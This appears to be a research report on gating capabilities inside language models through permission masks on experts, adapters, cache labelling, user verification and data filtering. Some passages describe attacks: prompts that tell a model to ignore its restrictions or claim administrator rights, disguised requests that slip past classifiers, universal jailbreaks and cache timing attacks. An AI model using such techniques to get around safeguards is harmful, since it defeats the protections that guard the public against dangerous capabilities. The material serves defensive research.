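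A faster version sorts the domains into clusters in advance and searches only the cluster nearest to the user's text. It forms these clusters from all the domains, so changing a forbidden domain's texts could change which permitted experts share a cluster, and therefore which ones the system considers. The researchers present this version as secure too, because it recalculates the centre of each cluster from the permitted domains, but it doesn't seem to meet the strict definition. A user would probably learn very little from the difference, though.

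To combine the three experts, the system weights each one by how well it has predicted the text so far:

w(j) = Pⱼ(text so far) / Σ Pᵢ(text so far), summed over the selected experts.

If one of two experts gave the text so far three times the probability the other did, it gets a weight of 0.75 and the other gets 0.25. This step needs no training, so no forbidden data can enter through it.

### Accuracy and cost

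The researchers tested GPT-2 on 50 Reddit forums and another small model, OPT, on 79 code repositories in five programming languages. They treated each forum or repository as a security domain and drew 500 random access policies for the forums and 790 for the code. Perplexity was on average 11.5% lower than the public model's with one forum accessible, and 38% lower with all 50. Fine-tuning an ordinary model on all the forums, with no access control, lowered it by 48%. For code, perplexity fell by 44–62% with every repository accessible, compared with about 75% for the ordinary model. Even a user with access to everything therefore loses some of the benefit of the protected data.

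In a test with 10,000 domains, the system answered at most 1.9% more slowly than the plain model and used up to 13% more memory on each processor. But it ran the three experts at the same time on three processors, so it needed about three times the computing power. Averaging the three experts' weights into a single expert avoids the extra computing, but on the forums it reduced the best improvement from 38% to 29%.

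The accuracy and speed tests also used different settings. The system normally read 10,000 tokens of the user's text before choosing experts in the accuracy tests, but only 100 in the speed tests. It could recognise many of the forums from 128 tokens, but a few required about 8,000. A user who types a short question might therefore get less suitable experts than the system chose in the accuracy tests.

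### Users with several permissions

Other researchers have built similar systems from LoRA adapters. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) divides a collection of documents among adapters so that an organisation can restrict access to parts of the collection or delete them. *AC-LoRA*, a design for company chatbots, selects adapters by the user's permissions and by each adapter's similarity to the question.

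Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, trained one adapter per domain and compared three ways of serving a user who is allowed to access several domains. The system can run the adapters together and average their outputs, merge their weights in advance, or use a new adapter trained on all of the user's domains.

The researchers measured the utility gap, which is a model's score on a domain's questions with the right adapter minus its score with an adapter for other domains. On a set of short factual questions in ten domains, with two domains accessible, the gap in accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.59 with a newly trained adapter, 0.20 when the two adapters ran together, and 0.18 when their weights were merged. With more than two domains, running the adapters together led to what the researchers call catastrophic performance degradation.

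Training a new adapter for each combination of domains works best, but each added domain can double the number of combinations. GRAM largely avoids this problem.

### Keeping the permission out of the prompt

All of these designs require the system to identify the user. In Jayaraman and colleagues' design, the surrounding software checks the user's credentials, looks up which domains the user is permitted to access, and attaches that list to each request. The user never sees the list and can't change it.

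*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) puts the permission in the prompt instead. Its system, LOCKET, protects personal information in a company's fine-tuning data. When the prompt starts with a special key token, a small trained network selects an adapter that reveals the information. Without a valid key, the network selects one that hides it. Outsiders can't type the key because it isn't in the public vocabulary, and later text can't affect the choice because the network uses only the first position. The network chose the right adapter in every test, but its behaviour is learned, so this doesn't guarantee that it always will. Anyone who steals a key can also use it until the organisation replaces it.

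Huang and Singh take the decision away from both the prompt and any learned component. Their server receives a permission from a trusted identity service, separately from the user's text. The permission is a single value, τ, which is 1 if the user may use the private experts and 0 otherwise. The software then adds a mask to the router's scores before the router chooses:

| | Added to scores of public experts | Added to scores of private experts |
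|---|---|---|
| Permission granted (τ = 1) | −∞ | 0 |
| Permission denied (τ = 0) | 0 | −∞ |

An authorised request therefore uses only private experts in the layers that have them. In the main experiment, those layers were the last two of the Qwen model's 48, with 16 private experts in each. Both kinds of request share everything else, including the attention parameters.

Nothing the user types can change τ. A user can claim to be an administrator or tell the model to ignore its restrictions, and the reply may even appear to comply, but the private experts still can't run. This guarantee holds only if the attacker can't alter the identity service, the masking code, the model's weights or the machine.

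Huang and Singh separate three claims: that the private experts did not run for a denied request, that training changed only the private experts and their router, and that the private experts make the model better at some task. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

### Did the private experts stay off?

In symbols, the claim about execution is

τ = 0 ⇒ Exec ∩ E_priv = ∅,

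where Exec is the set of experts that ran during a request and E_priv is the set of private experts. To test it, Huang and Singh wrote 64 scenarios in eight groups. In some, the user ordered the model to ignore a denial, imitated a system message, or named private tools. In others, the permission was missing or badly formatted, changed between requests, or differed between requests that the server was processing together. The last group tried to reuse stored computations from an authorised request. The scenarios produced 96 decisions to deny access, and no private expert ran after any of them.

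The routing log could have been wrong, so the researchers attached a separate counter to each of the 32 private experts. The counters recorded 11,616 token vectors entering the experts, which exactly matched the log, and none came from a denied request. This is good evidence that the software worked as designed in these scenarios, but it isn't a formal proof, and the same researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence.

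They compared this with a LoRA adapter of almost the same size, trained on the same data. They added a permission check meant to turn the adapter off for denied requests. Parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times when access was denied, compared with about 2.9 million times when it was allowed. The count doesn't show whether those calls affected any answer, but it means an operator couldn't truthfully report that the adapter had stayed off. Because the researchers added the check after the main experiment and tested only one implementation, the result doesn't show that adapters can't be switched off reliably.

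### Did training change anything else?

To keep the private examples from influencing the shared parameters, Huang and Singh froze the original model and trained only the private experts and the part of the router that chooses among them. In all three training runs, a digital fingerprint of the frozen weights was the same before and after training.

Together with the result on execution, this gives much the same protection as non-interference. If a user is denied access to an expert, the answer comes only from weights that the private examples never changed, so it can't contain anything the model learned from those examples. But this doesn't protect anything the original model learned before the new training.

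### Did the private experts help?

The table gives the percentage of tool-use tasks that the models completed correctly.

| Model and test | Number of tasks | Original public model | With private experts | With LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tasks similar to the training data | 100 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen, tasks from another source | 75 | 50.7 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen, sealed test | 160 | 15.0 | 14.4 | – |
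| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, tasks similar to the training data | 100 | 9.0 | 36.0 | – |

The gain of 5 points comes from just five tasks that the private experts solved and the public model didn't. The public model solved no tasks that the private experts missed. If the private experts made no difference, all five tasks would favour them by chance about once in 32 tries. The gain of 21.3 points is much stronger evidence. Three language models graded the answers without being told which system had produced them, and their grades showed a similar gain of 18.7 points.

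For the sealed test, Huang and Singh fixed every choice in advance and looked at the tasks only once. The tasks required the model to follow complicated constraints. Access control worked correctly, but the private experts made almost no difference.

Replacing public experts also lowers the model's scores at first. When authorised requests used copies of the private experts that hadn't yet been trained, Qwen's score fell to 49.0% on the first test and 46.7% on the second, below the public model's. Training had to make up this loss before it could produce any gain. Letting the router choose freely from both public and private experts gave only 56.0% and 58.7%, perhaps because the private experts had always worked without the public ones during training.

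### Separate caches

To predict the next token, the attention part of each layer uses vectors called keys and values for every earlier token. A server that handles thousands of users saves time by caching these vectors instead of recomputing them. If two requests start with the same text, the server can often use the same cache for both.

Reusing cached keys and values across requests can defeat an otherwise perfect mask. The keys and values in one layer depend on the experts that ran in the layers below. If a denied request reuses the cache of an authorised one, the private experts' results enter its computation even though no private expert runs. In the Qwen experiment, the private experts were in the last two layers, so only the last layer's cache could carry their results. In a model with restricted experts in every layer, almost the whole cache could carry them.

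Huang and Singh label each cache with the permission, the model version and the version of the private experts. The server uses a cache only if its label matches the request. If a user loses access during a conversation, the server has to reprocess the earlier text without the private experts. That text still includes the answers the user has already received, so revoking access doesn't remove the information in them.

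vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can already separate caches. *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how vLLM identifies each stored block by a hash, a short code calculated from the tokens in the block, all the text before it, and the name of any LoRA adapter in use. An operator can also add a secret value called a salt, and only requests with the same salt can share a cache. A provider could give each capability profile its own salt.

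The salt also prevents a timing attack. A request runs faster when its opening text is already in the cache, so an attacker could guess someone else's prompt and see whether the answer comes back unusually quickly. Huang and Singh did not analyse leaks through timing or memory use, so their guarantee doesn't cover such leaks.

Keeping a separate cache for each capability profile reduces how much processing users can share. If a provider puts the same 2,000-token instruction before every request, it can normally process that instruction once and reuse the result for everyone. With 16 profiles, it might have to process and store the instruction 16 times.

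### Mixed batches, failures and logs

Servers also process many requests together in a batch, which uses the hardware more efficiently. Some of those requests may be authorised to use an expert while others aren't, so the software needs a separate mask for each request. Huang and Singh tested batches of eight that alternated authorised and denied requests, and each request reached only its own group of experts.

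Checking the system by comparing answers can falsely indicate a leak, because batching can change a model's output. On the tasks from another source, the denied model's output differed from the original public model's on 99 of 100 tasks, although no private expert ran. The researchers had generated the two sets of outputs in separate batches, which can cause small numerical differences. These can change one token, and with it the rest of the answer. In the sealed test and on DeepSeek, the two models' outputs were identical.

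The system should also fail closed, meaning it denies access whenever it can't confirm permission. Huang and Singh's software grants access only if the permission field contains the logical value "true". It denies access if the field is missing or contains a number or the word "true" stored as text. Failing closed prevents an error from opening the restricted experts to everyone, but a fault in the identity service would also cut off a vetted laboratory.

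The software records which group of experts each token used, in which layer, and under which permission. The operator can use these records to show an auditor what ran. The records also reveal who has access to what and when they use it, so the operator has to restrict access to them and delete them after a reasonable time.

### Memory for many profiles

A shared model uses much less memory than a separate model for each profile. At two bytes per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up about 60 gigabytes, and the 151 million private parameters add 0.3 gigabytes. Huang and Singh measured a peak of 61.4 gigabytes in the authorisation tests. Separate models for 16 profiles would need about 960 gigabytes.

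The saving is smaller if the restricted experts make up a large part of the model, because the server has to keep them in memory even when most of its users can't reach them. A provider could instead run two groups of servers, one with the restricted experts and one without. This would also keep those experts off the machines that serve the public. But each group would need enough capacity for its own busiest hours, and the number of groups would grow with the number of profiles.

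Huang and Singh tested only one private group, which a user either could or could not use. They did not test several restricted subjects in one model, or a service spread over many machines. Tiwari and colleagues' system handled hundreds of access policies, but on models that are tiny by current standards.

### Execution and capability

When Huang and Singh denied access to the private experts in the same software, Qwen still solved 41 of the 75 tasks from another source, compared with 54 when it could use those experts. The same mechanism made a much larger difference on DeepSeek, at least on tasks similar to its training data, where the score fell from 36% to 9%. The original DeepSeek model could do very few of these tasks, so a user without access to the private experts had little to fall back on.

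The LoRA comparison shows that execution and capability have to be measured separately. With access denied, the adapter version solved 41 of the 75 tasks, the same number as the model whose private experts had stayed off completely, even though parts of the adapter had run 1,225 times. A test of tool use couldn't have detected this fault, and the routing log couldn't have shown how many tasks a denied user could still complete.

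Tiwari and colleagues control the data behind each expert much more strictly, but their results show a similar gap. They tested their system on text from a forum or repository whose expert the user couldn't access. Lacking that expert made predictions clearly worse when few others were available, but when many were, it reduced the best improvement over the public model by only about 8 percentage points for the forums and 4 for Python code. The 50 forums included one for basketball and another for the NBA, so a user without access to one could still use an expert that had learned from the other.

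Non-interference still holds here, because it protects particular texts rather than whole subjects. To withhold virology this way, a provider would have to put every text that teaches virology into the restricted domain, including those in the public data that trained the original model. That would raise the same labelling problem as data filtering.

The clearest case comes from Jayaraman and colleagues, who used an algorithm to sort biomedical questions into ten groups and trained an adapter on each. The groups covered much the same material, so the model answered each group's questions about equally well with any adapter, and the utility gap was close to zero. The researchers still confirmed that the system was running only the permitted adapter. They used membership inference, which uses a model's predictions to judge whether particular texts were in its training data. The best version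 of this test identified the active adapter almost perfectly.

They conclude that membership inference is the better way to check whether access control works. That is right for protecting documents, where the question is whether forbidden texts influenced the answer. For dangerous knowledge, the utility gap is more relevant, and a gap near zero would mean that the restriction achieved almost nothing. Even a large gap doesn't show that the restriction is sufficient, because the denied user's score could still be high.

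Some researchers doubt that dividing parameters can ever provide this kind of separation. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "nearly impossible to cleanly separate" privileged knowledge from general abilities without degrading the model, and proposes controlling the model's internal vectors instead. Experiments on ordinary MoE models largely support this objection. Roland and colleagues' results with GRAM are evidence against it, but only for text prediction in small models.

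A mask like Huang and Singh's could control which users reach modules trained in that way, while the training would determine how much of the capability depends on each module. Huang and Singh's own design adds experts to a finished model, and they warn operators of such systems never to advertise denying access to an expert as proof that a user can't get the underlying ability from the model.

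## Who would get which experts, and how do providers limit access today?

A mask enforces permissions, but the provider still has to decide which subjects to restrict and what a user must prove to reach each one. Wybitul proposes content categories, which are groups of sensitive topics that the provider draws up with specialists in the field. Each category has a risk level and a verification requirement, and the system refuses requests in a restricted category until the user meets that requirement. The table gives the paper's example for the biology of pathogens.

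| Risk level | Example | What the user must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Proof of identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

Existing safety rules mostly list whole organisms or compounds, which is too coarse for deciding who can use which experts. Working with a dangerous pathogen requires knowing how to obtain it, grow it, purify it and operate specialised equipment. Wybitul would have human experts rate each kind of knowledge separately, according to how often it enables harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does something similar by listing the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves. But some harmful projects may consist entirely of steps that harmless research also needs, in which case rating the steps would not distinguish the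 two.

No one has trained modules this fine-grained. GRAM has a single module for virology, so a provider that controlled access by module would have to put low-risk and high-risk virology behind the same credential.

Commercial identity checks cost less than $2 per user. They would mainly deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. For high-risk categories, the provider could rely on certificates that governments already issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens.

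### Letting the expert trigger the check

The system also has to recognise when an answer falls into a restricted category. Training separate models would avoid this problem, but the provider might have to maintain dozens of them.

Providers also use classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and flag the restricted ones. Providers can update them without changing the main model. But a classifier has to work quickly, so it is sometimes less capable than the model it guards. An attacker can exploit this by disguising a request so that the model can interpret it but the classifier can't.

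Wybitul's third option uses the model's own experts to detect restricted content. The developer would first make a model unlearn the restricted subjects, then train a new model to imitate it, with an added expert for each category. Gradient routing would confine each category's knowledge to its expert, and the new model would learn to activate that expert only for content in its category.

An attacker who kept the expert inactive to avoid the check would lose its knowledge, whereas one who fooled a classifier would still have access to all the knowledge in the model behind it.

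The scheme was untested when Wybitul proposed it, and later experiments suggest that it would be hard to build. The expert has to hold knowledge that exists nowhere else in the model and stay inactive on other subjects. One REX model still used its removable experts considerably when processing general text. If any use of them triggered a check, the system would interrupt many ordinary conversations. GRAM has no learned router, so the scheme would have no activation to detect.

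Wybitul's activation check has an advantage over a mask like Huang and Singh's because it could show users which credential they were missing. A masked model may just give a worse answer, and the user may not know why. If the check was inconclusive about whether the content was restricted, Wybitul's system could let the model write the answer but log and review it before the user saw it.

### How many requests would need verification?

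If a model already refuses a request, offering verification can only help the user, who can still accept the refusal. Verification burdens users when it is added to questions that models now answer. Wybitul estimated this burden for a deliberately crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens, even harmless ones.

The estimate uses 1 million conversations from Claude's website that Anthropic had grouped by topic. Topics whose descriptions contained terms such as "virus", "bacteria" or "infect" made up 0.85% of the conversations, and all biology topics made up 2.98%. For comparison, Wybitul cites a wrongful refusal rate of about 0.5% for one of Anthropic's classifier systems.

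The figure is rough. The search terms included "neuro" and "protei", so it counts a good deal of neuroscience and protein chemistry. The conversations came only from free and Pro accounts, which leaves out companies and laboratories that connect to the model through their own software. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show that most people would never need to verify themselves, while a microbiologist might need to for most of a day's work.

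Wybitul discusses two objections to verification:

- **Privacy.** Linking real names to questions makes surveillance and leaks more harmful. Wybitul's answer is clear privacy policies and tools such as Clio, which Anthropic uses to study conversations while protecting privacy. This only partly answers the objection, since an investigator tracing an incident would still need to know who asked what.
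- **Fairness.** Some legitimate researchers live in countries that don't offer the required certificates. Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and approve such people manually in the meantime.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI do now

Both companies already relax restrictions for verified users, without using modules. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply for Mythos through a verification programme for one of those fields.

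Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers. When Anthropic launched the first version in June 2026, flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users received a notice. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most research questions in biology and many in cybersecurity, and passes them to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.

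Anthropic can lift the safeguards for one field at a time. At the June launch, its cybersecurity partners got the model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. This amounts to offering different users different capabilities from one set of weights, although every version still contains all the knowledge.

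Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides approved users into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks to test a system's security | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
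| Specialized | Authorised attacks on power grids or flight systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants must prove their identity and describe their work. The Red Team tier also requires background checks and evidence of the team's skills. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government. Some uses, such as extortion, remain forbidden in every tier, and the biology safeguards stay on.

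OpenAI limits access through both adjustable safeguards and separate models. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift in April from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets access. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, now has a middle and a high level of access above the standard one. OpenAI's table of models lists reduced refusals for GPT-5.6 Sol at both of these levels, but for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra only at the high level. GPT-6 Cyber requires the high level and a separate approval. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes this model as trained to find exploitable weaknesses while staying within the limits that researchers set. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reported that it went first to a small number of approved customers.

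For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites applications only from organisations. The research must fit the institution's mission, and the institution must name someone to monitor insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI provides access to its most capable biology models through GPT-Rosalind, which has a separate application. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks anything associated with weapons.

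No provider appears to have announced a production model that limits which experts a user can reach, and Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models. Both companies describe their programmes as using safeguards, refusals and separate models.

### Would modules work better?

Modules would replace the classifier or the separate model, but the provider would still have to verify its users. An approved user who misuses the model, or someone who steals an approved user's account, could defeat any of the three methods.

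| | Separate models | Classifiers | Restricted modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Whole subjects | Individual requests | Whole subjects |
| Main cost | A model for each profile | Extra computing on every request, frequent updates | One more complicated training run |
| Resistance to misuse | High if the public model never learned the subject | Depends on detecting each attack | Depends on how little knowledge remains outside the module |
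| Burden on users without approval | No help with the subject beyond what the public model knows | Blocks, including some on harmless requests | Worse answers throughout the subject and perhaps in related ones |

Classifiers are easier to adjust than expert modules. The first Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, because Anthropic preferred overly broad safeguards to a later release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% while still barring virology and toxicology. Deutscher reports that Fable 5.2 is 55% less likely than its predecessor to block a safe request. Correcting a virology module whose boundary was too broad would probably require another training run.

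A classifier can also filter requests by purpose, as far as the wording reveals it. OpenAI's life-science programme can therefore permit detailed virology while refusing help with weapons. Restricting access to a module can't separate these uses if both need the same knowledge.

The main argument for modules is the risk of misuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly any request. Anthropic reported that outside testers in its bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Within weeks, a jailbreak prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the models for a time. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks that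 technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure covers only one known attack. Classifiers also don't protect stolen weights, and anyone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos.

The present system has little effect on most users. More than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. Biologists are affected much more, and in August 2026 Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models while it prepared an access programme with the US government. A masked virology module could spare biologists in other fields from false alarms, but only if masking left the model's knowledge of those fields intact. REX's public models did much worse on ordinary biology and health questions, which would affect many people with no interest in viruses.

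Modules wouldn't resolve the fairness objection either, because some legitimate researchers will fail a provider's access tests however it enforces the result. In an October version of its page on cybersecurity access, Anthropic says it may turn down an organisation because it can't verify the organisation's identity, because the organisation mainly serves military or police customers, or because of the laws where the organisation operates.

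### Limits that apply to everyone

Access programmes assume that some users should have a dangerous capability. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should also set limits that apply to everyone, and should treat this "capability control" as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment means making a model follow human intentions and values. What those intentions and values require depends on context, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. Capability control would forbid a model from giving detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal, whatever the context.

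By this definition, a virology module that approved users can switch on is not full capability control. Both companies already keep some prohibitions for verified users, so a provider could still combine the two approaches by using modules for dual-use knowledge and setting stricter limits on help with weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that such limits are hard to define for dual-use knowledge.

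They describe three places to impose control: the training data, the model's weights, and the system around the model. Data filters miss some relevant texts, fine-tuning can reverse changes to the weights, and anyone who downloads an open model can bypass the surrounding system, so they recommend using all three. They also distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it, and count any method that leaves the weights unchanged as suppression. Masking an expert would count as suppression under this definition.

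One objection is that a perfectly aligned model would need no separate control. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that a model that judges by context can still be deceived about that context. A second objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove without damaging general reasoning. The researchers concede that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making a capability harder to recover would stop most realistic attackers, who have limited resources.

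Siddiqui and colleagues also suspect that capability control causes most of the performance loss attributed to alignment training, and they point to models that refuse harmless requests. If they are right, moving some restrictions out of that training and into modules might reduce the loss. They report no experiment that separates the two causes.

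## What can a user still do when some experts are withheld?

The value of withholding an expert depends on what an excluded user can still do with the rest of the model. Removing an expert is meant to leave a model that performs as if it had never been trained on the withheld subject, so any ability that remains when the subject is thoroughly filtered out of the training data would probably also remain when the expert is removed.

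### A model that never read about the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several dense models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without texts related to biological threats. Their filter first looked for terms such as "pathogen", drawn from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. Over 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms, so the filter kept them without further checks. A small classifier could then review the rest, but the strictest version skipped this step and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, or 8–9% of the total.

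Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, far above random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a version that hides the choices from the model and measures the probability it assigns to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Their scores on subjects outside biology didn't fall.

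The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training protections. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned GRAM on only about half a million tokens, too few to show whether a model without its module would withstand as much.

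Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal vectors when it processes hazardous text.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A model can pick up a subject from fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents, although its developers had tried to train it on English alone. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this as a reason to filter individual tokens, which removes such fragments without discarding the text around them.

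Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a neighbouring subject to keep. A classifier labelled each token in the training text as medical or not. In one version, the model could still read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced each medical token.

After token filtering with placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. After filtering of whole documents, it did as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. GRAM and SGTM sort whole texts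 by subject, so labeling single tokens might give their modules sharper boundaries too.

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they caught up with an ordinary model. At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. Although the gap in medical ability grew with model size, the fine-tuning an attacker would need shrank in proportion to the original training, whichever method the researchers had used.

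A user who asks a filtered model about the missing subject may get a fluent but false answer. One model listed cancer and heart disease among the possible causes of dry lips. A provider would usually prefer a refusal. Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, the placeholder model refused health questions at twice the ordinary model's rate, with no notable increase in refusals of general requests. The document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as health questions. In some MoE models, refusals depend on a few experts, so any restricted configuration needs its own safety testing.

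### Hacking skill without hacking data

Much of medicine and virology consists of facts that a model can learn only from text that states them. Hacking depends more on general programming skill, and a model released in October 2026 shows how much hacking ability can remain when a developer removes the relevant training data.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the company's earlier open model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced this to security material in the texts used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

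Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In the test, each model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chooses. The programs include the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
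| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The scores for Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek model come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K3 was a strong starting point. In a separate test of hacking ability, the US standards agency NIST found that it outperformed GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in this field as of June 2026.

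Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The other 48 percentage points came from training that Moonshot had tried to clear of security material. The most likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes much the same skills as fixing one. Both require the model to read unfamiliar code, work out how it could fail, and test its ideas over many steps.

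Kimi K3.1 Pro had still read about hacking, because Moonshot removed material only from the later stages of training and the model kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned. Better general training may have helped it use that knowledge, and the removal may have missed some relevant data. The test also supplies the source code and a hint, so the model needs to recall fewer facts than in a real attack. Even so, the result is a warning for a provider that plans to withhold a cybersecurity module while leaving the model's programming ability intact.

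Moonshot's goal was also limited. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company told reporters it didn't want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot considers that goal met because closed models that had been public for at least three months were still better at hacking than the new Kimi model.

### Which subjects are likely to separate?

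O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering prevents a model from learning precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can remove. A propensity, such as a tendency to write toxic text, requires no precise knowledge, and earlier attempts to filter it out had mixed results. Hacking skill is a capability, not a propensity, but it may resist filtering for a similar reason, since a model can build much of it from ordinary programming.

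Facts about hacking may be easier to remove than hacking skill. REX brought scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions close to chance, although the models also lost a good deal of computer science knowledge. Those questions test knowledge and Moonshot's test measures skill, so a model might fail the first and still do well on the second. Neither team ran both kinds of test.

Rathi and Radford note the same gap between knowledge and capability. Their classifier finds tokens that contain medical knowledge, but these are not necessarily the tokens that make a model better at medicine. Some of the most useful training text for a dangerous task may look harmless.

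The table separates what the experiments found from what is still a guess.

| Ability to withhold | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about hazardous biology | Filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters scored at chance when they couldn't see the choices, with no loss outside biology | Much more capable models would also lack these facts |
| Medicine, while keeping biology | Filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored near chance on medical exams and slightly worse in biology | A narrower boundary, such as virology within medicine, would cost more in neighbouring subjects |
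| Exploiting software, while keeping programming | Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of tasks after Moonshot removed security data from later training | Removing a cybersecurity module would leave much of the skill in place |
| Planning and troubleshooting experiments | None of these studies tested it | It would behave more like hacking than like factual recall, because it draws on general reasoning |

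The entanglement that Anthropic warns about limits data filtering as well as GRAM. Separating modules better won't solve it, because even a model trained without the subject's texts would still have much of the unwanted ability.

### Looking up the missing material

A model that has never learned a subject can still use information about it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, because it interferes with a model's processing of such text as well as its recall.

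A more capable model might need less help to make up for withheld experts. A commenter on Roland and colleagues' forum post asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can keep learning while in use and work out missing knowledge for themselves. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest that a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few texts that slip past a filter, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool. Filtering would then become less effective beyond a certain model size, although it became more effective with each increase in size they tested.

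A reply to the comment defends GRAM by arguing that, to get instructions for a biological weapon from a model without virology knowledge, a user might have to feed it huge amounts of material on the subject. A company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor that material and step in before the model answers. Processing millions of tokens also takes computing power that the user wouldn't need if the model already had that knowledge. Rathi and Radford add that a model working through an unfamiliar subject has to write out much more of its reasoning, which gives a monitor more to detect than a short question would.

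How much protection withholding experts gives depends on what the user is missing. O'Brien and colleagues' models could answer a question about an abstract when given only that abstract. Supplying one abstract takes almost no effort and might not look suspicious, but someone who already has the right paper can read it without a model, so the model adds little. It is harder to protect against a user who doesn't know what to look for but has a model that can search the literature and combine what it finds.

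A provider that hosts the model can limit that search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to databases of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. The provider would then restrict access to a library instead of a set of experts, and could change the library's contents without retraining the model. Other users could still supply papers freely available on the web, so the provider would still need a monitor, though thousands of tokens of virology should be easier to spot than one carefully disguised question.

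### Models that users can download

The reply is much weaker for open models, because nobody monitors what happens on a user's own computer. Users can supply any documents, connect any search tool and read the model's reasoning. They can also undo a mask, so the developer would have to remove the restricted experts before publishing the weights. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from the company that developed GRAM with Anthropic, presents such removal as a way to make open models safer.

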